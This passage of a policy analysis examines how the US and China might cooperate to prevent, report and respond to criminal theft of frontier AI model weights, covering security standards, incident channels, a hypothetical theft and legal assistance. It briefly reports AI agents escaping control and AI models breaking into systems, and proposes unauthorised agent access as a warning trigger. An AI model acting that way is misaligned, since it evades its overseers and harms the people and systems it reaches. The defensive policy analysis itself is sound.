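Werbach (2025) observes in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* that many dangerous uses of AI, such as cyberattacks that exploit unknown flaws, also have military or intelligence value, and that neither country is likely to give them up. For similar reasons, neither is likely to promise to stop spying on the other's AI companies, so a security agreement that depended on such a promise would probably fail.

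Companies in both countries could aim for RAND's SL3, the security level meant to stop criminals and insiders but not intelligence services. Chinese intelligence could still hope to get into an American company at SL3, and American intelligence into a Chinese one. Each government could welcome the other country's companies reaching SL3, because it would gain protection from criminals and lose little of its own ability to spy.

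The argument depends on spies being better than criminals at defeating security, and RAND's experts disagreed about how much better they are. Some thought SL3 would stop everyone, in which case the spies would lose their access too. But if nothing can seriously hinder a leading state, a government gives up almost nothing by helping its rival reach SL3.

Criminals as well as spies can use most of the attack methods RAND listed, and an intelligence service presumably prefers using a stolen password to running a billion-dollar operation if the password is enough. A company that made those methods much harder would make spies spend more on each attempt and so make fewer attempts, even if it didn't keep them out. SL3 would therefore hinder spies too, though less than SL5 would.

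How much of that intelligence loss would come from cooperation depends on how secure each side's companies already are. If the leading American companies are already at about SL3, as one estimate suggests, an agreement that asked them to meet SL3 would take little away from Chinese intelligence. American intelligence might lose more, because Chinese companies may be starting from a lower level. But it doesn't need to steal models that those companies publish, so its loss would be concentrated in the few Chinese models that stay closed, which are also the ones Washington has most reason to keep from criminals.

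AI could undermine the argument. If AI lets a gang do in 2028 what only an intelligence agency could do in 2024, the protection needed to stop the gang will also stop many intelligence operations. Neither government could then ask the other for good security against criminals without also asking it to shut out spies. The argument is reasonably strong for SL3 today but could weaken within a few years. That is a reason to start with SL3 soon and to define the standard by the kind of attacker it must stop, such as ten professionals with a million dollars, because a general promise of "strong security" could mean almost anything.

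### An illustrative calculation

Even security advice meant only to stop criminals may reveal something, so a government has to weigh the lower risk of theft against the advantage it gives its rival. Suppose the United States is deciding how much to help a Chinese company that keeps the weights of a dangerous model private. All the numbers in this example are assumptions, chosen only to illustrate the tradeoff.

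If criminals stole the model, the expected damage to the United States would be $50 billion. A month of America's lead in AI is worth $10 billion to it. The United States has three options, and the percentages refer to the chance of theft within a year:

- It could persuade the company to adopt a published standard. This lowers the chance of theft by 1 percentage point and costs no lead. American intelligence loses access worth $100 million.
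- It could also explain how to put the standard into practice. The chance of theft falls by 2 points, but the United States loses 0.02 months of lead, or about 14 hours. The chance that someone steals an equally dangerous American model rises by 0.1 points, and the lost intelligence is worth $200 million.
- It could hand over the full design of an American company's defences. The chance of theft falls by 3 points, but the lost lead grows to 0.2 months, or six days. The chance of theft from an American company rises by 1 point, and the lost intelligence is worth $500 million.

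The net benefit is the reduction in the chance of theft multiplied by the damage a theft would cause, minus the three costs. For the second option, the benefit before costs is 2 percent of $50 billion, or $1 billion.

| In billions of dollars | Published standard | Practical advice | Full design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit from fewer thefts in China | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| Cost of lost lead | 0 | 0.20 | 2.00 |
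| Cost of more thefts in America | 0 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Cost of lost intelligence | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Net benefit | +0.40 | +0.55 | −1.50 |

On these assumptions, giving practical advice is slightly better than persuasion alone, and handing over the full design is a bad mistake. But giving the advice would do more harm than good if a month of lead were worth more than $37.5 billion, and someone who expects AI progress to speed up sharply might well value it that highly.

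The ranking also depends on how much damage a theft would cause. Suppose a theft did only half as much damage because a published model with the same abilities would soon be available. The net benefit would fall to $75 million for practical advice and $150 million for the published standard, making the standard the better option. The case against sharing the full design depends much less on the damage figure. Sharing it would beat practical advice only if a theft caused more than $2.1 trillion in damage, because the loss to American security would offset most of the gain to Chinese security.

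The calculation leaves out what the Chinese company would do without help. If it would have reached the same level of security within a year anyway, the advice only brings the benefit and the drawbacks forward. The calculation also leaves out anything China might offer in return, such as equally good advice for an American company.

### Parallel standards and a joint standard

Bucknall and colleagues distinguish coordination, in which countries pursue a shared aim separately, from collaboration, in which they do the work together. Their example of coordination is a statement on AI that ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed in Seoul in 2024. For collaboration, they cite a safety test that the American and British AI institutes ran together. To protect model weights, the United States and China could coordinate by each adopting its own security standard, or collaborate by writing one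 together.

Under parallel action, Washington and Beijing would each require their developers to protect certain models against a well-resourced gang, and each would announce that it had done so. Their engineers would never have to meet. Either country could also start alone, because guarding its weights makes it better protected whatever its rival does. This is unusual for an agreement between rivals. A country that gives up some of its missiles, for example, is weaker if its rival keeps all its own.

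A company that tightened its security alone could fall behind its competitors. Parallel US and Chinese rules would reduce this risk if they took effect at about the same time. Their main weakness is that the two countries' rules might not mean the same thing. For example, one government could count contractors as insiders while the other counted only employees. Either government could also weaken its own rules without telling anyone.

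A joint standard would settle such questions in a single text and make the two countries' results easier to compare, but it would take longer to negotiate, and each side might push for requirements that favored its own companies. Bucknall and colleagues note that states and companies have often used international standards this way, although they think the most influential standards bodies still work well. If the two countries developed security software together, either could hide a weakness in it. Developing the software in public and rewarding anyone who finds a flaw would reduce that risk but not eliminate it.

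A sensible compromise is to agree on the result and let each country choose its methods. Bucknall and colleagues think protocols suit cooperation between governments better when they specify outcomes instead of actions. They also point to international standards for cryptography, under which countries agreed on common requirements but kept their own secure systems. For model weights, the agreement could require security that would stop ten professionals with a million dollars and several months from copying the file, even if they started with an ordinary employee's access. An American company might meet this requirement with special chips, while a Chinese company that can't get those chips might keep the weights on machines with no outside connection when it isn't serving customers.

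### Judging compliance

A company's own claim that it meets the standard is the easiest evidence to get and the weakest. An independent audit would be better, but in the documents that Siddiqui and colleagues compared, American sources generally favour outside checks, while Chinese sources treat them as one option for a company that can't do the work itself. Werbach suggests that the countries could approve standards for accepting assessments across borders. For model weights, an American auditor could inspect American companies and a Chinese auditor could inspect Chinese ones by the same method. Each government would then receive the results without seeing the companies' defences.

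The auditors could hire professionals to try to steal a dummy file the same size as the real weights. A successful theft would show that the company had failed, but a failed theft would prove much less. If a gang had a 10 percent chance of success in each attempt, 29 independent attempts would still all fail about 5 percent of the time. Testers would therefore need 29 failures in a row to rule out a 10 percent chance with 95 percent confidence, which would cost $29 million at a million dollars an attempt. Repeated attempts on one company aren't really independent either, so a few attempts combined with an ordinary audit seem more practical.

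If neither government trusted the other's auditors, they would need some form of inspection. One model is the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory but limited what they could learn. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the observing country could use only certified sensors with an agreed resolution, and the host could inspect the aircraft before the flight or provide its own. An AI inspector could similarly use equipment the host had examined to check answers to a fixed list of questions, such as how many people can copy the weights and whether every copy needs two approvals.

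Even a well-designed inspection would have trouble finding undeclared copies of model weights. An inspector could confirm that the servers a company had listed were well guarded and still miss a copy on a researcher's laptop. Ruling that out would require searching the rest of the company, which neither government is likely to let the other's inspectors do.

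## Sharing threat information and warning of a theft

Better security makes theft less likely, but a skilled enough gang may still succeed. The victim's government then has to decide whether to tell the other country. The incident channel agreed in September could carry the warning. Bessent described it as a direct way for either government to notify the other swiftly of a serious incident involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The theft of an American model fits that description because the model is still American after it is stolen, although officials have talked more about agents escaping control.

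Officials hoped to agree on a basic framework for crises before the Shenzhen summit and work out the operating details later, according to a South China Morning Post report cited by 최 in *미중, 선전 APEC계기 AI 협력 틀 구축 논의, 기술패권 경쟁 속 실무협의*. Whether anyone would send a warning of theft depends on those details.

| What the channel needs | What exists publicly in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A duty on companies to report to their own government | American state laws and Chinese cybersecurity rules, with gaps |
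| A threshold for telling the other country | Proposals only |
| Named staff at each end | None announced |
| Agreed contents of a message | Proposals only |
| A time limit | Domestic deadlines, but none between the governments |
| Rules on what the receiver may do with the news | None |

### Companies' duty to report

Each government can warn the other only about incidents it knows of. Al-Sayed (2026) points out in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* that the nuclear lines between Washington and Moscow carried information about each government's own actions. AI developers, by contrast, are private companies, and some of this year's break-ins by AI models became known only because the companies reported them. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that both governments would first have to make the big AI companies report serious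 incidents at home.

California already requires developers to report some thefts of model weights. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* lists theft of weights among the "critical safety incidents" that developers must report under a state law called SB 53. But the law covers a theft only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a gang has copied a model and is looking for a buyer, but nobody has been hurt yet, the developer has no duty to report the theft on that ground. Reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services, which may forward them to the federal government but doesn't have to. Developers have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows about 72 hours.

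China's deadlines are much shorter. Under national rules in force since November 2025, an operator of critical infrastructure must report a significant cybersecurity incident within one hour. Other companies have four hours to tell the provincial cyberspace office, which must pass the most serious cases to Beijing within another hour. The rules grade incidents partly by direct economic loss, and a loss of 5 million yuan (about $700,000) triggers a report. They cover hacked networks in general, so a company could dispute how much it had directly lost when a thief copied a file and left the original in place.

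If both countries' reporting rules worked as written, Beijing could hear of a serious theft from a Chinese company within five hours of its discovery. An American developer could lawfully say nothing until someone got hurt, though most would probably call the FBI the same day because they would want help. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson and Koh for the think tank IAPS, describes domestic reporting in both countries as underdeveloped. It argues that the governments should still start building the channel now, because it will take time and the risks are growing quickly.

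### What should trigger a message

Most of the published ideas about a trigger are based on harm or on something an AI system has done. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that the two sides would probably focus on incidents causing serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI-driven attack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's likely trigger comes earlier, when an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. She would want both leaders told quickly if an incident affected nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure.

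The Institute for Security and Technology puts more emphasis on contact before anything goes wrong. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) say that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking". The institute has also used methods from intelligence work to develop a way to detect early signs that people are losing control of an AI system. Kelly presented it at forums in Shanghai and Beijing, according to the institute's *Ahead of Beijing*.

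A warning is most useful after the gang has stolen the file but before it has attacked anyone, and most of these triggers would miss a theft at that stage. The hospital in Chan's example would not yet have closed. Triolo's trigger and Sisson's second category would apply only if the gang had used AI to break in, which is becoming more likely. The institute's warning signs concern the behaviour of models, although similar methods could help to spot a gang approaching contractors at several AI companies.

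The most precise proposal, *Incident reporting*, also would not cover a theft by a human gang, because it covers only disruption by an AI system. It proposes that governments report such disruption when it kills or seriously harms more than one person, costs more than $200,000, or breaches or disrupts critical infrastructure for over an hour. The financial threshold is also so low that reports of ordinary frauds involving chatbots could overwhelm the channel.

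Karson and Koh give the uncontrolled spread of weights stolen by non-state actors as one reason for having a US–China channel. Triolo also lists model theft among the subjects for a "crisis management mechanism" between the two governments. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, think his list goes beyond what the next phase of talks can reasonably achieve. They would accept a commitment to get in touch between scheduled meetings when something urgent happens, which might be enough for a first warning of a theft.

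A trigger for theft warnings would have to depend on the copying itself and what the model can do, because the harm comes later. For example, a government could send a warning when it had good evidence that someone had copied most of the weights of a model covered by the agreement. Karson and Koh would exclude incidents clearly attributable to a state. That exclusion would matter little, since the victim will rarely know who the thief is in the first hours of a theft.

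### Staff, contents, deadlines and use

Bessent and He Lifeng lead the dialogue, but they can't be on call at all hours to handle warnings. Karson and Koh suggest that the State Department run the American end with CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, which already deals with the main developers. On the Chinese side, they suggest the foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University would prefer a dedicated military hotline, according to *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026), but his concern is automated cyber exchanges between the two armed forces. Civilians are the better choice for handling a criminal theft because they deal with the companies and the banks.

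The people at each end also need similar expertise, because a message about stolen weights would do little good if the diplomat who received it did not know what weights were. MacCarthy and Schonander recall that the United States sent technical experts to the Geneva talks in 2024, while China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade.

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University wants the US and Chinese governments to agree on contact points, types of incident and emergency procedures, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Karson and Koh would limit messages to technical facts, excluding accusations and intelligence. A theft notice within those limits could include the time of the theft, whether the copy was complete, roughly what the model could do and any sign of a sale.

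It could also include cryptographic fingerprints, which are short codes computed from pieces of the file. Chinese police who found a suspicious file could compute the same codes and check for a match without learning anything else about the model. Fingerprints computed from many small pieces would still identify the file if a few weights were changed, but not if the whole file were converted to a more compact number format, which people often do to save memory. They would therefore be most useful in the first days after a theft.

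*Incident reporting* would give governments 48 hours to pass on a warning. If an American company took the 72 hours that New York allows and Washington then took 48 more, Beijing would hear of a theft five days after the developer found out. A gang that could send out a terabyte in 2 hours and 13 minutes could deliver 54 copies of that size, one after another, in those five days. A deadline of a few hours for a brief first notice, with details to follow, would suit a theft much better.

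Nobody has proposed detailed rules on what the receiver may do with a warning, and this may be the hardest part. Triolo told VOA that how long the channel lasts would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. Cybersecurity teams already mark messages to show how far the recipient may pass them on, and a theft notice could carry similar marks. These might let the receiver warn its banks and police but not name the developer in public. Another rule could bar the receiver from acquiring the stolen model, but the sender would have trouble checking whether it obeyed.

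### Earlier lines of communication

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after messages between their leaders had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that Washington used it during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1967 President Johnson told Moscow that American aircraft taking off in the Mediterranean were going to help the Liberty, a US Navy ship that Israeli forces had attacked. The line worked because the Soviet leaders could have mistaken the flights for an attack, and Johnson revealed nothing sensitive by explaining them. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* argues that the hotline was valuable because it kept adversaries in contact during crises, not because it produced arms control treaties.

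In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which operate around the clock and exchange the notices that arms control agreements require. This work gave the staff regular practice with short messages in a fixed format. In 2013 the centres also began handling cyber incidents. President Obama used their communication line on 31 October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election. By then he was making an accusation, and a communication line cannot make the other side act on one.

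The closest precedent for a duty to warn comes from nuclear power. Geopolitechs says the Chernobyl disaster led directly to international accident reporting. The Soviet Union announced the accident of 26 April 1986 two days later, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Five months after the accident, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It requires a country to notify "forthwith" any state that a release of radiation could affect, giving the time, place, likely cause and expected spread. Each country must keep a contact point available at all times. The receiver may use the information freely unless the sender gave it in confidence.

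China and the United States are both parties to the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, so each has already accepted, for reactors, most of the terms the AI channel lacks. But fallout crosses borders and other countries can measure it, so the Soviet Union gained little by keeping quiet about Chernobyl. Other countries can't detect the copying of a file, so a government that concealed a theft of model weights might never get caught. Unlike a warning about fallout, a warning about stolen weights could also lead the government that receives it to try to buy them.

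Direct lines between Washington and Beijing have a worse record. China did not answer calls after American planes bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after an American and a Chinese aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001, according to Karson and Koh. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* recounts a similar failure in February 2023, just after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country. The American defence secretary tried to reach his counterpart on the Defense Telephone Link, and the Chinese military did not connect the call. A call on that line requires 48 hours' notice even when both sides are willing to talk.

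Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, whom Baptista and Chen quote, blames the way China makes decisions. She says nobody in the Chinese system wants to speak to the Americans until the top leadership has settled on a response, which "may take days if not longer". Beijing has also used silence to show displeasure. After Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022, China suspended several military and law enforcement dialogues.

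A written warning of a theft could avoid some of this trouble because it doesn't depend on someone answering the telephone. It is useful as soon as a duty officer reads it and sends it to the right technical office. The officer would need standing permission to send it on without asking the leadership first, which the two governments could agree on in advance. Karson and Koh also want civilian agencies to run the channel because military contacts are especially likely to suffer when relations worsen.

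### Routine exchange between emergencies

Regular contact makes it more likely that someone will read an emergency message and know what to do with it. NIST's workshop slides, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish information sharing from incident reporting. Information sharing is continuous, goes in several directions and helps everyone learn, while an incident report is a formal notice to a designated authority that something serious has happened.

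To help prevent theft, the two countries would routinely tell each other which groups target AI developers and how they work. American officials might describe a fake job offer that a gang sent to engineers, or a type of contractor account that kept appearing in break-ins. A gang that fails against Anthropic may try Moonshot next, so each country would gain from the other's experience. Chan thinks cooperation could start with sharing limited technical information that doesn't reveal sensitive details, according to EconoTimes.

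Sharing hackers' methods is safer than sharing their names. Some hackers work both for a government and for themselves, so if the United States shared a list of the gangs it was watching, Chinese intelligence might learn which of its contractors American investigators had noticed. China would run the same risk by sharing its own list. Describing the fake job offer would reveal much less, although it could still show the gang's friends how the company had caught the gang.

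The exchange would also start out uneven. The American Security Project's *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* (2025) reviewed 30 AI companies and found that 60 percent of the American ones, and none of the Chinese ones, published detailed information on new risks involving their products or customers. Washington could therefore share a good deal of already public information and give up little by doing so, while Beijing would have to share information it had never released. Chinese officials might consider this unfair, but without that information the Americans would learn nothing from the exchange.

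*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, proposes one standing body for sharing threat information and warning of thefts. It would agree on definitions, exchange routine information, set procedures for urgent notices and review each incident afterwards. Godek and Elmgren model it on the regular US–China talks on military safety at sea. They conclude that the two countries can sustain such dialogues when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides get something useful. The review would be particularly valuable after a theft, because the country that sent the warning could learn whether it had helped anyone.

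### A hypothetical theft, hour by hour

In a hypothetical case, an American company has finished training a model that is about as good at hacking as GPT-6 Astra but has not announced it. On a Friday evening, a criminal gang gets in through a contractor's account and copies the weights, which take up one terabyte, in 2 hours and 13 minutes.

At hour 10 an engineer notices the unusual traffic. This is an optimistic assumption, because some of this year's AI incidents came to light only months later. The company has to choose between calling the government at once and checking first. An early call might let investigators freeze the rented server that received the file before the gang moves it. But the traffic might be a badly scheduled backup, and a company that is about to sell shares will not want to report a theft that didn't happen. A rule that let companies send a provisional report and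 withdraw it without penalty would make the early call easier.

By hour 16 the company has confirmed from its logs that a complete copy of the model was stolen, and it tells Washington. US officials must now decide whether to tell Beijing. The gang could use the model to attack Chinese banks as easily as American ones, and a warning would give the Chinese banks time to prepare. If the gang later used the American model against a Chinese power company, an early warning would also help show that the US government had not ordered the attack. Beijing would find that much harder to believe if it learned afterwards that Washington had known about the theft for days.

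Yet at hour 16 nobody knows who the thieves are. If they do some work for Chinese intelligence, a warning would alert their employers that the company has noticed the theft. It would also reveal that the company has a dangerous model nobody outside had heard of. Waiting a few hours to learn more seems defensible, provided someone has set a time to reconsider.

At hour 30 the gang advertises the model on a criminal forum for $3 million, with samples of its output. Staying silent now protects less, because every reader of the forum knows that the model exists. Delay also does more harm, since each buyer can resell the model. But Washington has a new reason to keep quiet, because a Chinese agency that learns of the sale could pay $3 million for a model that cost vastly more to train.

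Beijing could reasonably consider buying the stolen model to find flaws in Chinese software before criminals did. Chinese institutions have no approved way to do this. Anthropic left them out of the programme that gave selected organisations access to Mythos, and its chief executive refused a request from a Chinese think tank, as MacCarthy and Schonander report. Washington could weaken the motive to buy by sending Beijing the fixes for flaws the stolen model is known to find. It would have to leave out flaws that nobody has fixed yet, because anyone with a list of those could use it to attack systems.

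How much the warning adds to this danger depends on whether Beijing would have learned of the sale anyway. If Chinese intelligence has a 60 percent chance of spotting the advertisement unaided, and would buy the model half the time it knew about the sale, it has a 30 percent chance of getting a copy without any warning. A full message, naming the forum and the seller, would raise the chance of spotting the sale to 90 percent and the chance of a purchase to 45 percent. A limited message, saying only that a capable hacking model is loose and giving the fingerprints and available fixes, would raise the chance of spotting the sale to 70 percent and the chance of a purchase to 35 percent.

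Suppose also that if the Chinese government obtained a copy, it would shorten the US lead by two months, each worth the $10 billion assumed earlier, and that a serious criminal attack with the model would do $50 billion of damage. A full warning would lower the chance of that attack by 10 percentage points, and a limited warning would lower it by 8.

| | Full message | Limited message |
|---|---|---|
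| Added chance that Beijing gets a copy | 15 points | 5 points |
| Cost of that added chance | $3 billion | $1 billion |
| Benefit from a lower chance of attack | $5 billion | $4 billion |
| Net benefit | +$2 billion | +$3 billion |

All these numbers are made up, but the limited message remains better than silence over a wide range of values. It becomes worse only if a copy in Beijing's hands would cost the United States more than $80 billion, or eight months of lead. The full message becomes worse than silence at about $33 billion. The full message does worst when the gang is selling privately. If Chinese intelligence had only a 10 percent chance of hearing about the sale on its own, a full message would raise the chance of a purchase by 40 percentage points and cost $8 billion, compared with a benefit of $5 billion.

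At hour 36 Washington sends the limited message. The duty officer in Beijing can pass it to the Cyberspace Administration and the banks, send it up to the leadership and wait, or do nothing. Acting on it protects Chinese companies and encourages the Americans to send the next one. But the officer may fear that even an acknowledgement would look like an unauthorised reply to the United States, so the two sides should agree beforehand that confirming receipt is not an admission of anything. Beijing will probably ask about the seller. Washington could answer once Chinese police had opened a case, when more detail would be more useful for catching the gang.

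If the stolen model were Chinese, Beijing would face the same decisions. It would have less reason to fear that Americans would buy it, because American companies already have better models in most fields, although American intelligence agencies might still want to study a closed Chinese one. Beijing might worry more about embarrassment, since Bessent already blames Chinese models for AI-based attacks and a warning would give him another example.

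## Pursuing the thief and limiting use of stolen copies

A warning about stolen weights helps banks and power companies prepare, but the thieves still have the weights. Police can arrest them and seize their servers, websites can take down copies, and cloud companies can refuse to rent computers to anyone running the model. Seizures and removals work best in the first hours, when there may be only one copy to find. But in the cases the United States and China have made public, cooperation between their police has taken months.

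### Arresting thieves and removing copies

Police can charge a thief years after the break-in, so an arrest is useful however many copies of the weights exist. It can also lead investigators to the buyers. But an arrest does nothing about the copies, and a gang that expects prison has little to lose by publishing them.

To seize a server, police normally get a court order and have the hosting company disconnect the machine and hand over its disks. If the thieves first sent the weights to a rented server, that server may hold the only stolen copy for a few hours, and seizing it then could leave them with nothing. Seizure soon becomes much less effective as the thieves make backups. In February 2024 police from several countries took down 34 servers belonging to the ransomware gang LockBit, which was back online within a week. Someone with a stolen model could recover more easily than LockBit,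 which had to rebuild a whole criminal business, because a backup of the weights needs only a spare hard drive.

Websites will often delete a file when its owner complains, usually on copyright grounds. Meta sent such complaints after its model leaked in 2023, but people kept sharing it through BitTorrent, which passes pieces of a file directly between users and has no central site to complain to. If the developer or the police had a 90 percent chance of removing each copy, they would have a 35 percent chance of removing all of them if there were 10, and about a 0.5 percent chance if there were 50. Removing most copies still has some value because a casual criminal may never find the rest, though a determined one needs to find only one.

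### Recognising a stolen model

A website or cloud company can act only against a model it recognises. A government might send cryptographic fingerprints of the stolen files with a warning, but these no longer match once the thief has converted or encrypted the files. Cloud companies also don't generally search their customers' disks. Confidential computing, which could protect a developer's weights from a server's owner, would also hide a thief's copy.

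Investigators can instead test how a suspicious model behaves. Before any theft, the developer would train its model to give particular answers to secret, meaningless questions. If an unrelated model had an independent one in a thousand chance of giving each answer, it would match all the answers in a three-question test by accident once in a billion tests. Retraining might erase some planted answers, so the developer would want to plant many.

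Similar outputs are much weaker evidence, because a distilled model can also sound like the original. An American company that mistook a Chinese imitation for a stolen copy could start a serious diplomatic quarrel. The secret questions reduce this risk because an imitator is unlikely to have asked them.

But investigators have to be able to ask the model the questions. They can pose as customers if a gang sells access to it, but they may never get the chance if the gang keeps the model for its own attacks.

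### Refusing computing power

Cloud companies keep some influence over the use of stolen weights even after the weights have spread, because everyone with a copy needs powerful chips to run it. Refusing to serve a customer who has a copy hinders that customer even if no one finds the other copies.

Cloud providers would have difficulty telling which customer to refuse. A thief rents a large server and keeps it busy, as do many legitimate users of open-weight models. Suppose 10,000 customers rent such servers and one of them is running the stolen model. A monitoring system that catches the thief 95 percent of the time but wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else would flag about 100 innocent customers. The provider could reasonably ask everyone flagged who they are and what they are doing, but it could hardly cut them all off.

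A thief who is refused service can try a small provider in a third country, break into another company's cloud account or buy chips. Even if refusals tripled the price of a server, a crime syndicate with a million dollars could still run a one-terabyte model for about a year and a half. Refusals are therefore a bigger obstacle to amateurs and to groups that want to run hundreds of attacks at once.

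Refusing to rent computing power to thieves would work better if American and Chinese providers refused the same customers, since the most powerful clusters are in their two countries. The two governments already disagree over who may rent them. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, as Global Times reported. Providers can follow such rules only if they know who their customers are, and knowing that would also help them refuse a thief. But Beijing might suspect that an American proposal to screen customers for thieves was also meant to keep Chinese companies from using the chips.

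### Legal means between the two countries

| Legal means | Status in early December 2026 | Use after a theft |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual legal assistance agreement of 2000 | In force | Searches, seizures and evidence, unless the receiving country refuses |
| Extradition treaty | None | None |
| UN Convention against Cybercrime | Not in force; China has signed it, the United States has not | None yet |

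The US Department of State's *Agreement on Mutual Legal Assistance in Criminal Matters* (2000) sets out terms that the two countries agreed to in Beijing in June 2000 and that took effect the following year. The US Attorney General and China's Ministry of Justice deal with each other directly. Either country can ask the other to find a person, take testimony, search premises, freeze or seize evidence, and help confiscate the tools of a crime. In an emergency, the receiving country may act on an unwritten request, but written confirmation must normally follow within 15 days.

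A country may refuse a request if the conduct isn't a crime under its own law. Hacking into a company to copy its weights should count as a crime in both countries, but distillation might not. A country may also refuse a request that would harm its sovereignty, security or "other essential interests". Before refusing, it has to discuss whether it could help under certain conditions, and afterwards it has to give reasons, but nobody can overrule it. China would almost certainly use this exception to block a search of a company that hacks for its intelligence services, and the United States would do the same for one of its own.

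The agreement has another gap, which matters far more for model weights than for bank records. If Chinese police seize a drive containing an American model, the Chinese state has the model. The agreement restricts how the country that requests evidence may use it, but lets the country that confiscates the tools of a crime dispose of them under its own laws. The two governments could agree to have an American official watch while Chinese police check the drive, keep what they need for the trial and destroy the rest. The Americans would still have to trust that nobody had copied the drive between its seizure and the check.

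Companies can't easily bypass the two governments to share evidence. The National People's Congress's *Law of the People's Republic of China on International Mutual Legal Assistance* (2018) governs requests for legal assistance both to and from China. It bars companies and individuals in China from giving evidence to foreign authorities without official approval, so a Chinese cloud company would need permission to send its logs to the FBI. American law also limits what US providers may give directly to a foreign government.

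The United States and China have no extradition treaty, which makes it hard to transfer suspects between them. The United States generally extradites people only under a bilateral treaty, though it accepts fugitives by other means, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's guide *International Extradition* (2020). The American statute, reproduced by the research centre TRAC, makes an exception for some foreigners who commit violent crimes against Americans abroad, but that exception wouldn't cover the theft of model weights. China does not extradite its own citizens.

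A Chinese thief in China would therefore have to stand trial there, with evidence from the United States, and an American thief would normally stand trial at home. A thief who travels is easier to catch. In 2018 Belgian police arrested Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, and Belgium extradited him to the United States, where a court later sentenced him to 20 years for trying to steal aviation secrets.

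### The UN Convention against Cybercrime

The UN cybercrime convention could eventually give the two countries another basis for cooperation. It provides for sharing electronic evidence, extradition and mutual legal assistance, according to Việt Nam News' *Việt Nam deposits instrument of ratification for UN Convention against Cybercrime*. It takes effect only after 40 countries ratify it. *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) reported that by 4 December 2026, 96 countries had signed but only three had ratified, and the United States had done neither.

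China signed the UN Convention against Cybercrime on 25 October 2025, the first day it was open for signature. In July 2026, the UN's official list of signatures and ratifications, *Convention des Nations Unies contre la cybercriminalité*, showed only Azerbaijan, Qatar and Vietnam as parties. The number of parties hasn't changed since then, so China has presumably still not ratified the convention.

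When other countries signed the UN Cybercrime Convention, the State Department told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that the United States "continues to review the treaty". According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *The U.S. and UN Cybercrime Convention*, American critics say that signing would make the United States complicit in a treaty with too few human rights protections, while supporters argued that Washington could not improve the text by leaving the negotiations. The Washington think tank FDD (2025) fears that authoritarian governments would use the convention to force the United States to help suppress dissent.

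Even if both countries joined, the convention probably wouldn't replace the missing extradition treaty. Vietnam has declared it will treat the convention as a legal basis for extradition only with parties that do the same, and the United States generally requires a bilateral treaty to extradite anyone.

Governments are already discussing a supplementary protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention, and the UN will meet in January 2027 to consider negotiating one. China has proposed that companies providing technical support, advertising or payment services could be held liable if they knew, or should have known, that criminals were using them, according to *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026). If "technical support" included renting out servers, cloud companies would have a strong reason to look for stolen models. But China also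 wants to criminalise deliberately spreading false information with AI, which the United States would find hard to accept.

Theft of weights probably doesn't need a new offence. Anjum and Abdalla explain that the convention is technology-neutral, so it can already apply to crimes involving AI. Britain wants new offences added only if the convention is insufficient and other international agreements leave a genuine gap. An offence for breaking into a computer to copy weights would probably meet neither condition.

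### The 2015 agreement on commercial cyber-theft

The closest precedent for a promise about stealing technology dates from Xi's visit to Washington in September 2015. Nine days before the summit, Barack Obama called alleged Chinese theft of trade secrets "an act of aggression that has to stop", as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit*.

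According to the White House's *President Xi Jinping’s State Visit to the United States* (2015), the two governments agreed not to conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets and give their companies a competitive advantage. They also agreed to answer requests for help promptly, investigate cybercrimes, collect electronic evidence and act against malicious activity "emanating from their territory". Ministers would meet twice a year to review the speed and quality of each side's responses, and the governments would use a hotline to handle disputes over requests.

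China's own list, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015), also rules out state support for stealing trade secrets to help a country's companies, and adds that companies should not use illegal methods to profit from technology. The agreement doesn't cover spying for other purposes, so a government that stole weights to help its AI companies would break it, but one that stole them to plan cyberattacks probably would not.

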